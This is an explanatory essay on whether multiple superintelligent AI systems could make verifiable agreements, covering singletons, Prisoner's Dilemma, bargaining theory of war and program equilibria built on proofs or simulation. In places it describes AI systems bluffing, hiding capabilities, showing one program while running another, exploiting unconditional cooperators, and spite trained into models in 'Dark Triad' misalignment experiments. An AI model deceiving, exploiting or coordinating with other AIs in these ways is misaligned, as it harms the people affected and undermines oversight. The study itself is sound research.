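# Cooperation among superintelligent AI systems: whether they can make verifiable agreements, and whether security requires a single AI

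## One superintelligence or several: the question and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all areas of thought. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying, and more than one may succeed at about the same time. These systems would probably not all have the same goals. They might compete for computing power, energy or territory, and each might endanger the others. They could fight, make an agreement, or combine into a single system.

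The first question is whether several superintelligences could make agreements that each could rely on, when any of them might be far better at deception than any human negotiator. The second is whether a world with several superintelligences is less secure than a world with one. The second answer depends partly on the first. If the systems cannot rely on each other's promises, peace between them depends on a balance of power that the next technical advance may upset, and a single dominant AI seems safer. If they can, much of the argument for a single AI disappears, although people would still have reason to ask whose interests the agreements served.

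Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that writers use "superintelligence" to mean systems that exceed human cognition across domains, a universal form of intelligence, or AI with transformative economic effects. A system could fit the third sense without fitting the first, for example by doing routine office work cheaply and in bulk. The first sense is the useful one for questions about treaties and wars, because a system that outclasses people in virtually every area of thought also outclasses them at strategy, deception and detecting deception.

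### Counting AIs and counting rulers

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *the polarity problem draft*, call a future shaped by a single superintelligence unipolar, and one shaped by several, through cooperation or conflict, multipolar. The terms come from international relations, where scholars often reserve "bipolar" for a world with two centres of power. But "multipolar" sometimes covers every case with more than one centre, according to the EA Forum's entry on polarity. A future shaped by two superintelligences would be multipolar in that broader sense.

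People often confuse a singleton with a single superintelligence. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if no other entity were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could also be one. Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic" because it could contain many independent agents with their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does.

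Bostrom's least obvious example of a singleton, a moral code, is the most relevant to AI. If the code requires followers to favour one another, and enough agents adopt it and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders may find it in their own interest to join, and the code can spread to everyone. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even though no person or machine is in charge. A treaty among superintelligences could qualify under the same conditions, but an ordinary treaty, which a strong signatory can leave at will, would not.

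The number of AIs therefore does not determine whether there is a singleton. A lone superintelligence that human governments could still destroy would not be a singleton, while ten superintelligences bound by rules that none of them could break would amount to one. Definitions of "multipolar" also differ. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, holds that a world where a central power punishes defectors is no longer meaningfully multipolar. Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's definition, such a world would still be multipolar if several superintelligences continued to shape the future within it.

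Bostrom's definition is so broad that the claim that only a singleton can be secure is nearly a tautology. A singleton can by definition suppress threats to itself, and any arrangement strong enough to remove the danger of war among several AIs would almost count as one. The claim that only a single *AI* can be secure is substantive and disputed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer for humanity, while Bostrom says a good singleton could end arms races and warns that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation at once.

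### Deconfliction, cooperation and merger

Agreements between powerful AIs could aim at quite different things, and some are much easier to reach than others.

Deconfliction keeps independent actors from colliding or misreading each other, and it requires no shared goals. Two hostile air forces flying over the same country can agree to use different altitudes and keep a telephone line open. Neither gains by breaking the altitude rule while the other keeps it, because doing so risks a crash. The difficulty is in choosing one of several equally good rules and making sure both sides know it.

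Cooperation, in the sense that matters for treaties, means securing a mutual gain despite a temptation to cheat. Two AIs that agree not to build some weapon both save the cost and the danger, but the one that builds it secretly may come out ahead of an honest rival. Here a shared rule is not enough. Each side needs some reason to expect compliance from a party that would profit from breaking the rule. (Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" more widely, for the whole process by which a society arrives at good stable patterns of behaviour and avoids bad ones. Deconfliction would fall under that heading too.)

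In a merger, the parties stop being separate. Two AIs might combine their goals into a weighted compromise and hand their resources to a common successor that pursues it. After that, nobody is left with a private interest in cheating, so keeping promises is no longer a problem. The risk is instead in the handover, when each party has to be sure that the other has given up everything it had and that the successor has the agreed goals. If every superintelligence in the world merged this way, the result would very probably be a singleton.

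The boundaries between these arrangements can shift. A telephone line for reporting accidents is pure deconfliction as long as neither side can gain from a false report. Once one side can pass off an attack as an accident, it has an incentive to cheat, and the parties again face the problem of cooperation.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists study that temptation with a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two superintelligences, A and B, have agreed to ban a weapon. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate by keeping the ban or defect by secretly building the weapon. The numbers below measure how good each result is for each party, with A's payoff first.

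| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A side that defects against a cooperator gets the highest payoff, 3, and the exploited cooperator gets −1. Mutual cooperation gives each side 2, and mutual defection gives each side 0. Any numbers in the same order produce the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition as T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is what a side gets by defecting against a cooperator, and S (sucker) is what that cooperator gets. Each side gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. With the numbers used here, a side that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 3, whatever the other side does.

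If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. A's beliefs about B make no difference. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1 on average and defecting is worth 3*q*, so defecting is always better by 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. This weakens the hope that intelligence alone will bring peace, because A would do better by defecting even if it could predict B's move perfectly.

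B can reason the same way, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own. A side that switches alone from mutual defection drops from 0 to −1. The other outcomes in the table are not equilibria, because a side that is cooperating can always gain by defecting. Its payoff rises from 2 to 3 if the other side cooperates, and from −1 to 0 if the other side defects.

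In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, had colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. (The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does.) The players did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that repeated play is a different game because players can punish a defection in later rounds. He described a strategy of cooperating until the other side defects, then defecting in every later round. If the probability of another round is always *d*, steady cooperation against this strategy is worth 2/(1 − *d*), while defecting earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore does at least as well as defecting whenever *d* is at least one third.

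Neighbours who expect to go on trading can easily meet that condition, but it offers less reassurance about superintelligences. Leskelä observes that as the stakes of a competition rise, one party may become able to wipe out the others, and would then not need to worry about punishment in later rounds. A system's good behaviour when the stakes are low is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when they are high.

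Another way out is credible commitment, a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe will take effect. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has made a commitment that the other can hardly doubt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the content of the commitment matters as much as its credibility. If A binds itself to cooperate no matter what, B defects and gets 3. A has to bind itself to cooperate *if and only if* B does. B then gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates.

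A promise to cooperate is not enough, because a party that planned to cheat would make the same promise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes how computer programs might do better. A program can inspect its opponent and cooperate only if it can verify that the opponent will cooperate too. If no player could gain by submitting a different program, game theorists call the result a program equilibrium. Leskelä notes, however, that an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise may also be able to bind itself to carry out a threat.

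### How AI systems differ from states and people

Game theory is in principle neutral about who the players are, but *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that its developers mostly had in mind humans, or bodies whose decisions humans make. AI systems differ in ways that matter for negotiation. Source code determines what an AI agent does, so a rival that has the code can sometimes predict the agent by reading it or running a copy in simulation, which is impossible with a human negotiator. One limit, examined in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), is that an agent may draw on a source of randomness that the simulator cannot predict. Designers can also choose an AI's preferences. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that people who bargain through a representative often want one who is less desperate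 for a deal than they are. They can only choose among the human representatives available, but they can give an AI nearly any preferences they like, and an AI might even choose new preferences for its future self. An AI could use that freedom to build a successor that keeps its agreements or one that never backs down, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" in which such choices destroy the gains from agreement. Trivedi and colleagues observe that changes that take an organisation months can take an AI system days, so an accurate description of a rival may be out of date within a week.

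It is unclear whether all this makes AIs better negotiators than people. A copy of a rival's code is of limited use if a system cannot predict what the code will do in a new situation. Leskelä points out that early writers on AI safety often imagined elegant designs that any equally intelligent reader could understand, while modern training methods produce large, messy systems that may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Humans at least share an evolutionary history and are strongly adapted for social life. AIs trained by different developers using different methods might have neither advantage.

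### The position in December 2026

Developers already run AI agents in large teams. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a shift from exchanges between one model and one user to settings with many systems and people whose interests partly conflict. No single company is far ahead. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and that Google had also released new models.

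None of these systems is a superintelligence in the sense defined above. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from 30 November, OpenAI treats superintelligence as still to come and prefers many successful companies to a race with a sole winner. Its timing is disputed. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts projected.

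A close race today makes a multipolar start plausible, but if AI greatly speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can close it. Nobody has observed two superintelligences negotiating, so claims about how they would behave have to rest on game theory, the record of states and other human institutions, and experiments with much weaker systems.

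## Why capable and rational agents might still fight

War destroys things that the winner would have liked to keep. Two superintelligences that fight over a continent's computing power will wreck some of it and use up energy and machines in the fighting. If they could foresee roughly how the war would end, they could divide the prize accordingly and share what the war would have destroyed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) raised the puzzle of why states fight anyway, and argued that most accounts of war never address it. An explanation has to show both that war looked attractive to each side and what kept them from a settlement that both would have liked better.

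### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a divisible prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B does with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, A loses *cA* and B loses *cB* from fighting, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is therefore worth *p* − *cA* to A and 1 − *p* − *cB* to B.

A prefers a settlement to war if its share *x* is more than *p* − *cA*. B gets 1 − *x*, and prefers the settlement if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *cB*, which means *x* is less than *p* + *cB*. Both sides therefore prefer any *x* between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB* to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *cA* + *cB*, so it exists whenever fighting wastes anything.

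If *p* = 0.6, *cA* = 0.1 and *cB* = 0.15, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, and fighting destroys the remaining 0.25. Both sides do better than war under any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75. If they split the prize 0.6 to 0.4, matching their chances of winning, each side saves what it would have lost by fighting.

In this example, both sides expect to gain more from war than they lose by fighting, yet both would do better by settling. An expected net gain therefore can't explain why they fight, although it is a popular explanation for war. The absence of a world government explains why nobody stops A from attacking, but not why A would attack when a deal would leave it better off.

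Fearon's result needs three assumptions: that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys risk for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. The sides may of course disagree about the probability. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.7, A wants at least 0.7 and B wants at least 0.55, and no division satisfies both. But rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so Fearon concludes that a rational disagreement must come from something that one side knows and the other does not. (Analysts can also disagree because the problem is too hard for them, which Fearon counts as a limit on rationality. Superintelligences would be better analysts, but they would also be harder to analyse.)

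### Gambling on a secret

Suppose again that *p* = 0.6 and *cA* = 0.1, and that both sides know these numbers. Only B knows its cost of war, which is either 0.05 or 0.35. A thinks the two values are equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

B will let A have up to 0.65 if war would hurt B a little, and up to 0.95 if war would hurt B a lot. If A demands 0.65, B always accepts and A gets 0.65. If A demands 0.95, B accepts only if war would hurt it a lot, which is true half the time. Otherwise they fight, and war is worth 0.5 to A. Demanding 0.95 therefore gets A an average of 0.725, so A does better by demanding it, even though this leads to war half the time.

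If war breaks out, A gets 0.5 on average and the low-cost B gets 0.35, so both would have done better with a split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Yet A made no error, given what it knew. It would have made the safe demand if it had thought the chance of facing a high-cost B was below one third, or if its own cost of war had been above 0.25. Fearon proves that when B's cost can take any value in a continuous range, A's best demand still carries some risk of war if A's own cost of fighting is low enough. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article on Fearon's theory, therefore compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads.

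B can't convince A that its costs are low just by saying so. A low-cost B would say it truthfully, but a high-cost B would make the same claim, because it would be 0.3 better off if A believed it. A signal carries information only if a bluffer would hesitate to send it, and Fearon notes that signals that meet this test, such as mobilising an army, can themselves make war more likely.

Sometimes a side can prove its strength only by revealing information that would weaken it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once, and Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Fearon points out that the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's assertions about the quality of its forces, and that explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. An AI whose advantage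 was a flaw that its rival hadn't found in its own software would face the same problem, because proving that the flaw existed could let the rival fix it.

Secrets do not explain every war, however. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood each other's strength and resolve quite well. Powell also argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because what it had learned about Hitler made it confident that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. If that is right, two superintelligences could be completely transparent to each other and still fight.

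### Other ways to miss a settlement

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities or more. It defines a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility, which means the agent picks the action with the highest average value, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. A conflict is costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the part of this work that covers causes, Clifton lists private information, inability to commit, indivisible stakes with no lottery to settle them, and miscoordination. Preferences for conflict are treated separately, because an agent that likes fighting may not find it costly.

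Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma fail to cooperate because they cannot commit to it. The same problem can start a war when one side is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength later.

When the stakes cannot be divided, the parties can hold a lottery instead of fighting. Two princes cannot share a throne, for example, and a dispute over the Spanish succession set off the Franco-Prussian war. If a lottery gives A the throne with probability 0.6, it is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war with the same odds is worth 0.5 and 0.25. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, but a destructive one, so a lottery with the same odds and no fighting is always better for both sides. The loser might still refuse to accept the result and fight anyway,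 so Powell classes indivisibility as a commitment problem. Clifton counts it as a separate cause of conflict only for agents that have no way to randomise, and it is hard to imagine that two superintelligences able to wage war on each other would lack a fair way to do so.

Agents can miscoordinate because the bargaining range contains many settlements. In the example with a range from 0.5 to 0.75, A might bind itself to accept nothing below 0.7 while B binds itself to concede no more than 0.55. Each side would have accepted the other's demand alone, but the two commitments together produce a war. Powell doubts that coordination failures explain much, since it is unclear why rational agents would stay in an outcome they all dislike when a better one is available. That objection is fair where both sides want the same outcome and only need to say so, but it has less force here because A and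 B want different settlements and may each have committed before learning of the other's commitment.

### Is the list complete?

Clifton argues informally that the list covers every costly conflict between rational agents, apart from a few implausible cases. The argument first considers agents who are in a Nash equilibrium and have no secrets. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues proved in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010) that in any two-player game, suitable conditional commitments can support every achievable result that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire either a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers. If both hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate and neither spouse can gain by switching.

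In another game, each player can fight or give way. Both get 2 if both fight, and both get nothing if both give way. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. No pair of moves gives both players more than 2, but each averages 5 if they toss a coin to decide who gives way. So if agents with no private information waste value in every equilibrium, they must lack either conditional commitments or a lottery.

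Private information can cause wasteful conflict if agents cannot or will not reveal it. In the remaining cases, agents may settle into a poor equilibrium when a better one exists, or they may misjudge each other's strategies and not be in equilibrium, as when two drivers in the game of chicken each expect the other to swerve. Clifton also allows for an unusual exception, in which an agent refuses to cooperate because it fears meeting someone who punishes cooperators and spares defectors.

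The reasoning holds up, but partly because its categories are broad. Researchers have modelled close to a dozen distinct rational causes of war, according to the survey *The bargaining theory of war and peace*. Powell describes one in which two sides must keep arming forever to deter each other, which may use more resources than a single war. Both would prefer to disarm together if each could trust the other to do it, so the case fits under inability to commit. But Powell warns that this label explains little if commitment fails in a different way every time.

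Peace is harder to keep among three parties than between two. Suppose any two of three AIs could easily overrun the other. If each holds a third of the resources, two of them can attack the third and take half each. The victim can then try to break up the pair by offering one of them more than half. A binding treaty among all three would end these shifts in alliance, but so would a binding pact between two against the third, and nothing in the list is a reason to expect the treaty to come first.

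The list also assumes that each side is a single agent with a single set of goals. Leaders sometimes start wars because they get the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon sets this cause aside but considers it very important in practice. An AI that fights on behalf of a company, or a superintelligence made up of many semi-independent copies, could have the same split between those who decide to fight and those who are harmed.

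### Agents that want to hurt each other

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. A vengeful agent is spiteful towards those it thinks have wronged it. An agent that punishes cheats only to deter cheating is not spiteful, even if its punishments are harsh.

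Spite can shrink the bargaining range from 0.5 to 0.75 to a single point. Suppose A minds each unit that B receives as much as it values a unit of its own, so that A's satisfaction is its own payoff minus B's. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to A, and a share of *x* is worth *x* − (1 − *x*) = 2*x* − 1. A will refuse any share below 0.625, which removes half the range. If B has the same attitude to A, B will refuse to give A any share above 0.625. The only division left gives A exactly 0.625, and both are indifferent between that and war.

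Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely and worries more about milder ones, such as a taste for risk, which narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and so make every other cause of conflict more dangerous. Powell's argument still applies to a risk-loving agent, which should prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds because the lottery avoids the war's destruction. But if no binding lottery is available, a risk-loving A will demand 0.95 from a secretive B where a more cautious A would settle for 0.65.

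AI systems could acquire spite in training. Macé and colleagues point out that if developers select the agent that scores highest relative to its rivals, an agent can do well by lowering its rivals' scores. A spiteful agent may also win concessions, because others believe it will fight even if doing so badly harms it. And a system that learns by imitating people may copy their habit of taking revenge when it does no good. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute performance instead, though they concede that rivals might make worse offers to an AI that seems less spiteful.

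Experiments show that preferences of this kind are easy to instil. Researchers gave GPT-4o further training on examples of risky decisions, such as choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50 (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The model became much more tolerant of risk, and when the researchers asked it to describe its approach to decisions, it used the word "bold". Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, used similarly narrow training to produce antisocial behaviour modelled on human traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. In both cases the researchers chose the training data to bring out the trait, so the results are weaker evidence about what ordinary training does.

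### Would superintelligences find the settlement anyway?

Some writers on AI think that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, because war wastes resources that an agreement could save. If two AIs disagreed about who would win, they could agree on a way of forecasting the result, perhaps with a simulation, and bind themselves to divide the prize accordingly. Clifton takes this possibility seriously. AIs might let rivals inspect copies of them, or might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. They might even share dangerous secrets on condition that the other side commits itself first. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves that this kind of arrangement can support outcomes with no waste.

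That conclusion depends on defining "rational" to include the ability to make binding promises. An agent may see that a binding promise would help and still have no way to make one that its rival can check. Whether superintelligences will be able to make such promises is largely an engineering question, and Clifton gives three reasons for doubt.

One reason is competitive pressure early in the development of advanced AI. An AI that takes time to make itself or its successors more transparent may fall behind a rival that spends the same time gaining power, so both may stay opaque even though both would prefer openness. Another reason is that AIs may be able to start destructive wars well before they can examine each other's workings or design trustworthy successors. Until they can, they may handle secrets and promises little better than human governments do. Both dangers might pass as the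 technology matures, but an early war could do irreversible damage before then.

Third, a complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that nobody could discover it without using a lot of computation to simulate what the civilisation would do. Its rivals would also have to check that it had disclosed the real information. Greater intelligence may not help, because such systems might grow harder to predict as fast as their rivals grew better at predicting. This is the most speculative of the three reasons, since it concerns systems far beyond any that exist.

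Even perfect tools for disclosure and commitment would not rule out miscoordination, because agents would sometimes have to commit before knowing what others had committed to. Imperfect tools could make matters worse. Clifton warns that if commitments become somewhat more credible, agents may make threats more boldly, and some of those threats will lead to the conflict they were meant to avoid.

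## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Suppose A and B each submit a computer program to decide on their behalf whether to keep the weapons ban. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". As before, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Game theorists call this a program game, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium for it in 2004.

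The earlier argument for defecting depends on treating B's move as fixed while comparing A's two moves. In a program game, A can treat B's program as fixed but not B's move, because B's program may act differently depending on what A submits. If A submits a program that defects, B's program may therefore defect when it would otherwise have cooperated.

Conditional promises can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai and colleagues describe two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both keep the promises. Programs avoid both problems because each responds to the other's text, not to its move, so the two texts determine the outcome as long as both programs eventually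 stop running.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and trace it to earlier work by two other writers.

If A and B both submit CliqueBot, both get 2. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot defects, and A gets 0 at best. Neither side can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and have no reputation to protect. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, because replacing one doesn't change the other's move.

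CliqueBot's weakness is that it treats harmless differences in code the same as hostile ones. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two copies will defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one, or writes one in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it. Two superintelligences could perhaps negotiate shared code first. Without that step, systems from rival developers would almost certainly fail CliqueBot's test, even if both were willing to cooperate.

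### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent's code will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call this program FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work uses the name DupocBot. The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can express claims about what programs do because programs and proofs can both be coded as numbers.

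DupocBot handles simple opponents easily. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DupocBot finds a short proof of this and cooperates too. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because no proof of cooperation exists.

The outcome is less obvious when two DupocBots meet. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, and neither is instructed to go first, so both searches seem bound to end without a proof. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs will cooperate because it would be better for them.

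They cooperate, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev. It depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that for any statement P, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself.

To apply the theorem, suppose that two people have written DupocBot in different ways. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".

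1. The code of each program shows that it will cooperate if there is a proof that the other cooperates.
2. If there is a proof of P, it also yields a proof that the first program cooperates and a proof that the second does.
3. Each program's search would then succeed, so both would cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof that if P is provable, then P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Each search therefore finds the proof it needs, and both programs cooperate.

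Löb's theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can prove "if L is provable, then P". It can also prove "L is provable", because checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give a proof of P, and the theorem assumes that if P is provable, P is true. So if L is provable, then P. This statement is equivalent to L, so the reasoning so far is a proof of L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

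None of these steps requires one program to run the other's search to the end, because a proof about a search can be much shorter than the search itself. People who predict defection overlook this and imagine each program waiting for the other to finish.

The argument favours cooperation only because DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell also define CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping the two moves throughout the argument shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though they cooperate by default, whereas two DupocBots cooperate.

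### Why nobody can exploit it

Logicians call a formal system sound if everything it proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so if the system is sound, the opponent really does cooperate. No opponent can get the payoff of 3 against DupocBot, and the most it can get is 2, by cooperating in a way that DupocBot can prove. Two DupocBots are therefore also a program equilibrium. But the guarantee covers only the code that DupocBot reads. If B shows one program and runs another, the proof doesn't apply to the program B runs.

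One objection concerns two DupocBots that run on separate computers and print their moves at the same moment. Neither output can affect the other, so it might seem that either program would do better to print "defect" at the last moment, since the other will cooperate anyway. Critch replies that this outcome is impossible, because a program that would do this is a different program, and DupocBot would have found no proof that it cooperates. A and B make the useful choice before the programs run, when they choose which code to submit.

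Barasz and colleagues see a different flaw in DupocBot. It cooperates even with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot before it will cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with DupocBot, but defects against CooperateBot. A superintelligence could similarly be reliable towards those who would retaliate and still exploit anyone whose cooperation is unconditional.

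### Proofs of limited length

Barasz and colleagues worked with searches through proofs of any length, which no computer can carry out, so a real program has to limit the length of the proofs it searches. Critch, Dennis and Russell use CupodBot and DefectBot to illustrate how much this limit matters. If CupodBot searches only proofs of up to 10 characters, it will not find a proof of the obvious fact that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and loses. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

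Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If a proof may have at most *k* characters, two DupocBots cooperate whenever *k* is above some threshold, because the length of the self-referring argument grows much more slowly than *k*. The argument has to mention *k*, but writing a number takes few symbols (a trillion has only 13 digits). It also has to include a proof that a certain proof exists, which makes it longer. As long as this doesn't add too much length, the argument fits within the limit when *k* is large enough.

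The result extends to programs that are not copies of each other. Critch shows that any two programs will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, their proof-search budgets are large enough, and each searches longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. The programs can have different budgets and be written in different languages. This improves on CliqueBot because developers who have never met could write programs that cooperate, provided they follow the same broad principle.

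The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists, but not that it is low enough for practical use. The simplest search checks every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, and an alphabet of 50 characters gives more than 10³³ strings of just 20 characters. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for real verification software, which searches more efficiently. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about what it will do may be difficult or impossible.

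### Simulating the opponent

A program can instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple remedy in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). With some small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

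When two such programs meet, each simulation has a probability ε of being the last. Eventually a simulated program cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program simulating it copies that move, as does each earlier program in the chain, so both original programs cooperate with certainty. If ε is 0.05, each chain contains 20 runs of a program on average.

Cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is not too large. Suppose B submits Oesterheld's program, and A submits one that cooperates against it with probability *p*. B's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, B's cooperation is worth 3 to A, and A's own cooperation costs A 1. A's average payoff is therefore

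3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with *p*, so A does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. If ε is above 2/3, A does better by always defecting, because B's program cooperates blindly so often that A gets more than 2 without ever cooperating.

*Robust program equilibrium* compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the repeated game described earlier, cooperation was worthwhile if the probability of another round was at least one third. The same condition applies here to the probability of another simulation, which is 1 − ε.

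Unlike DupocBot, Oesterheld's program can lose to a defector. Against DefectBot, it gets −ε on average while DefectBot gets 3ε. Making ε smaller reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. But the program is easy to write and works on opponents that nobody can analyse, including neural networks. Critch and colleagues argue that proof search could still take less computation than simulation if it starts with the hypotheses most likely to resolve the circularity.

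Two AIs might adopt different methods, so it matters whether the methods are compatible. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and DupocBot cooperate with each other. Let P be the statement that the simulating program cooperates with DupocBot. If P is provable, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, either at once or by copying. So if P is provable then P is true, and P follows by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot is also compatible with them if it tolerates the small probability ε with which the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. This is encouraging for systems from different developers, although all the compatible programs share the aim of rewarding cooperation and differ only in how they detect it.

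With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is below one half, this average exceeds one, and the simulations can multiply forever. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, prevents this but can make it unclear who is to blame. If A sees B defect in a simulation, B may have defected only to punish C.

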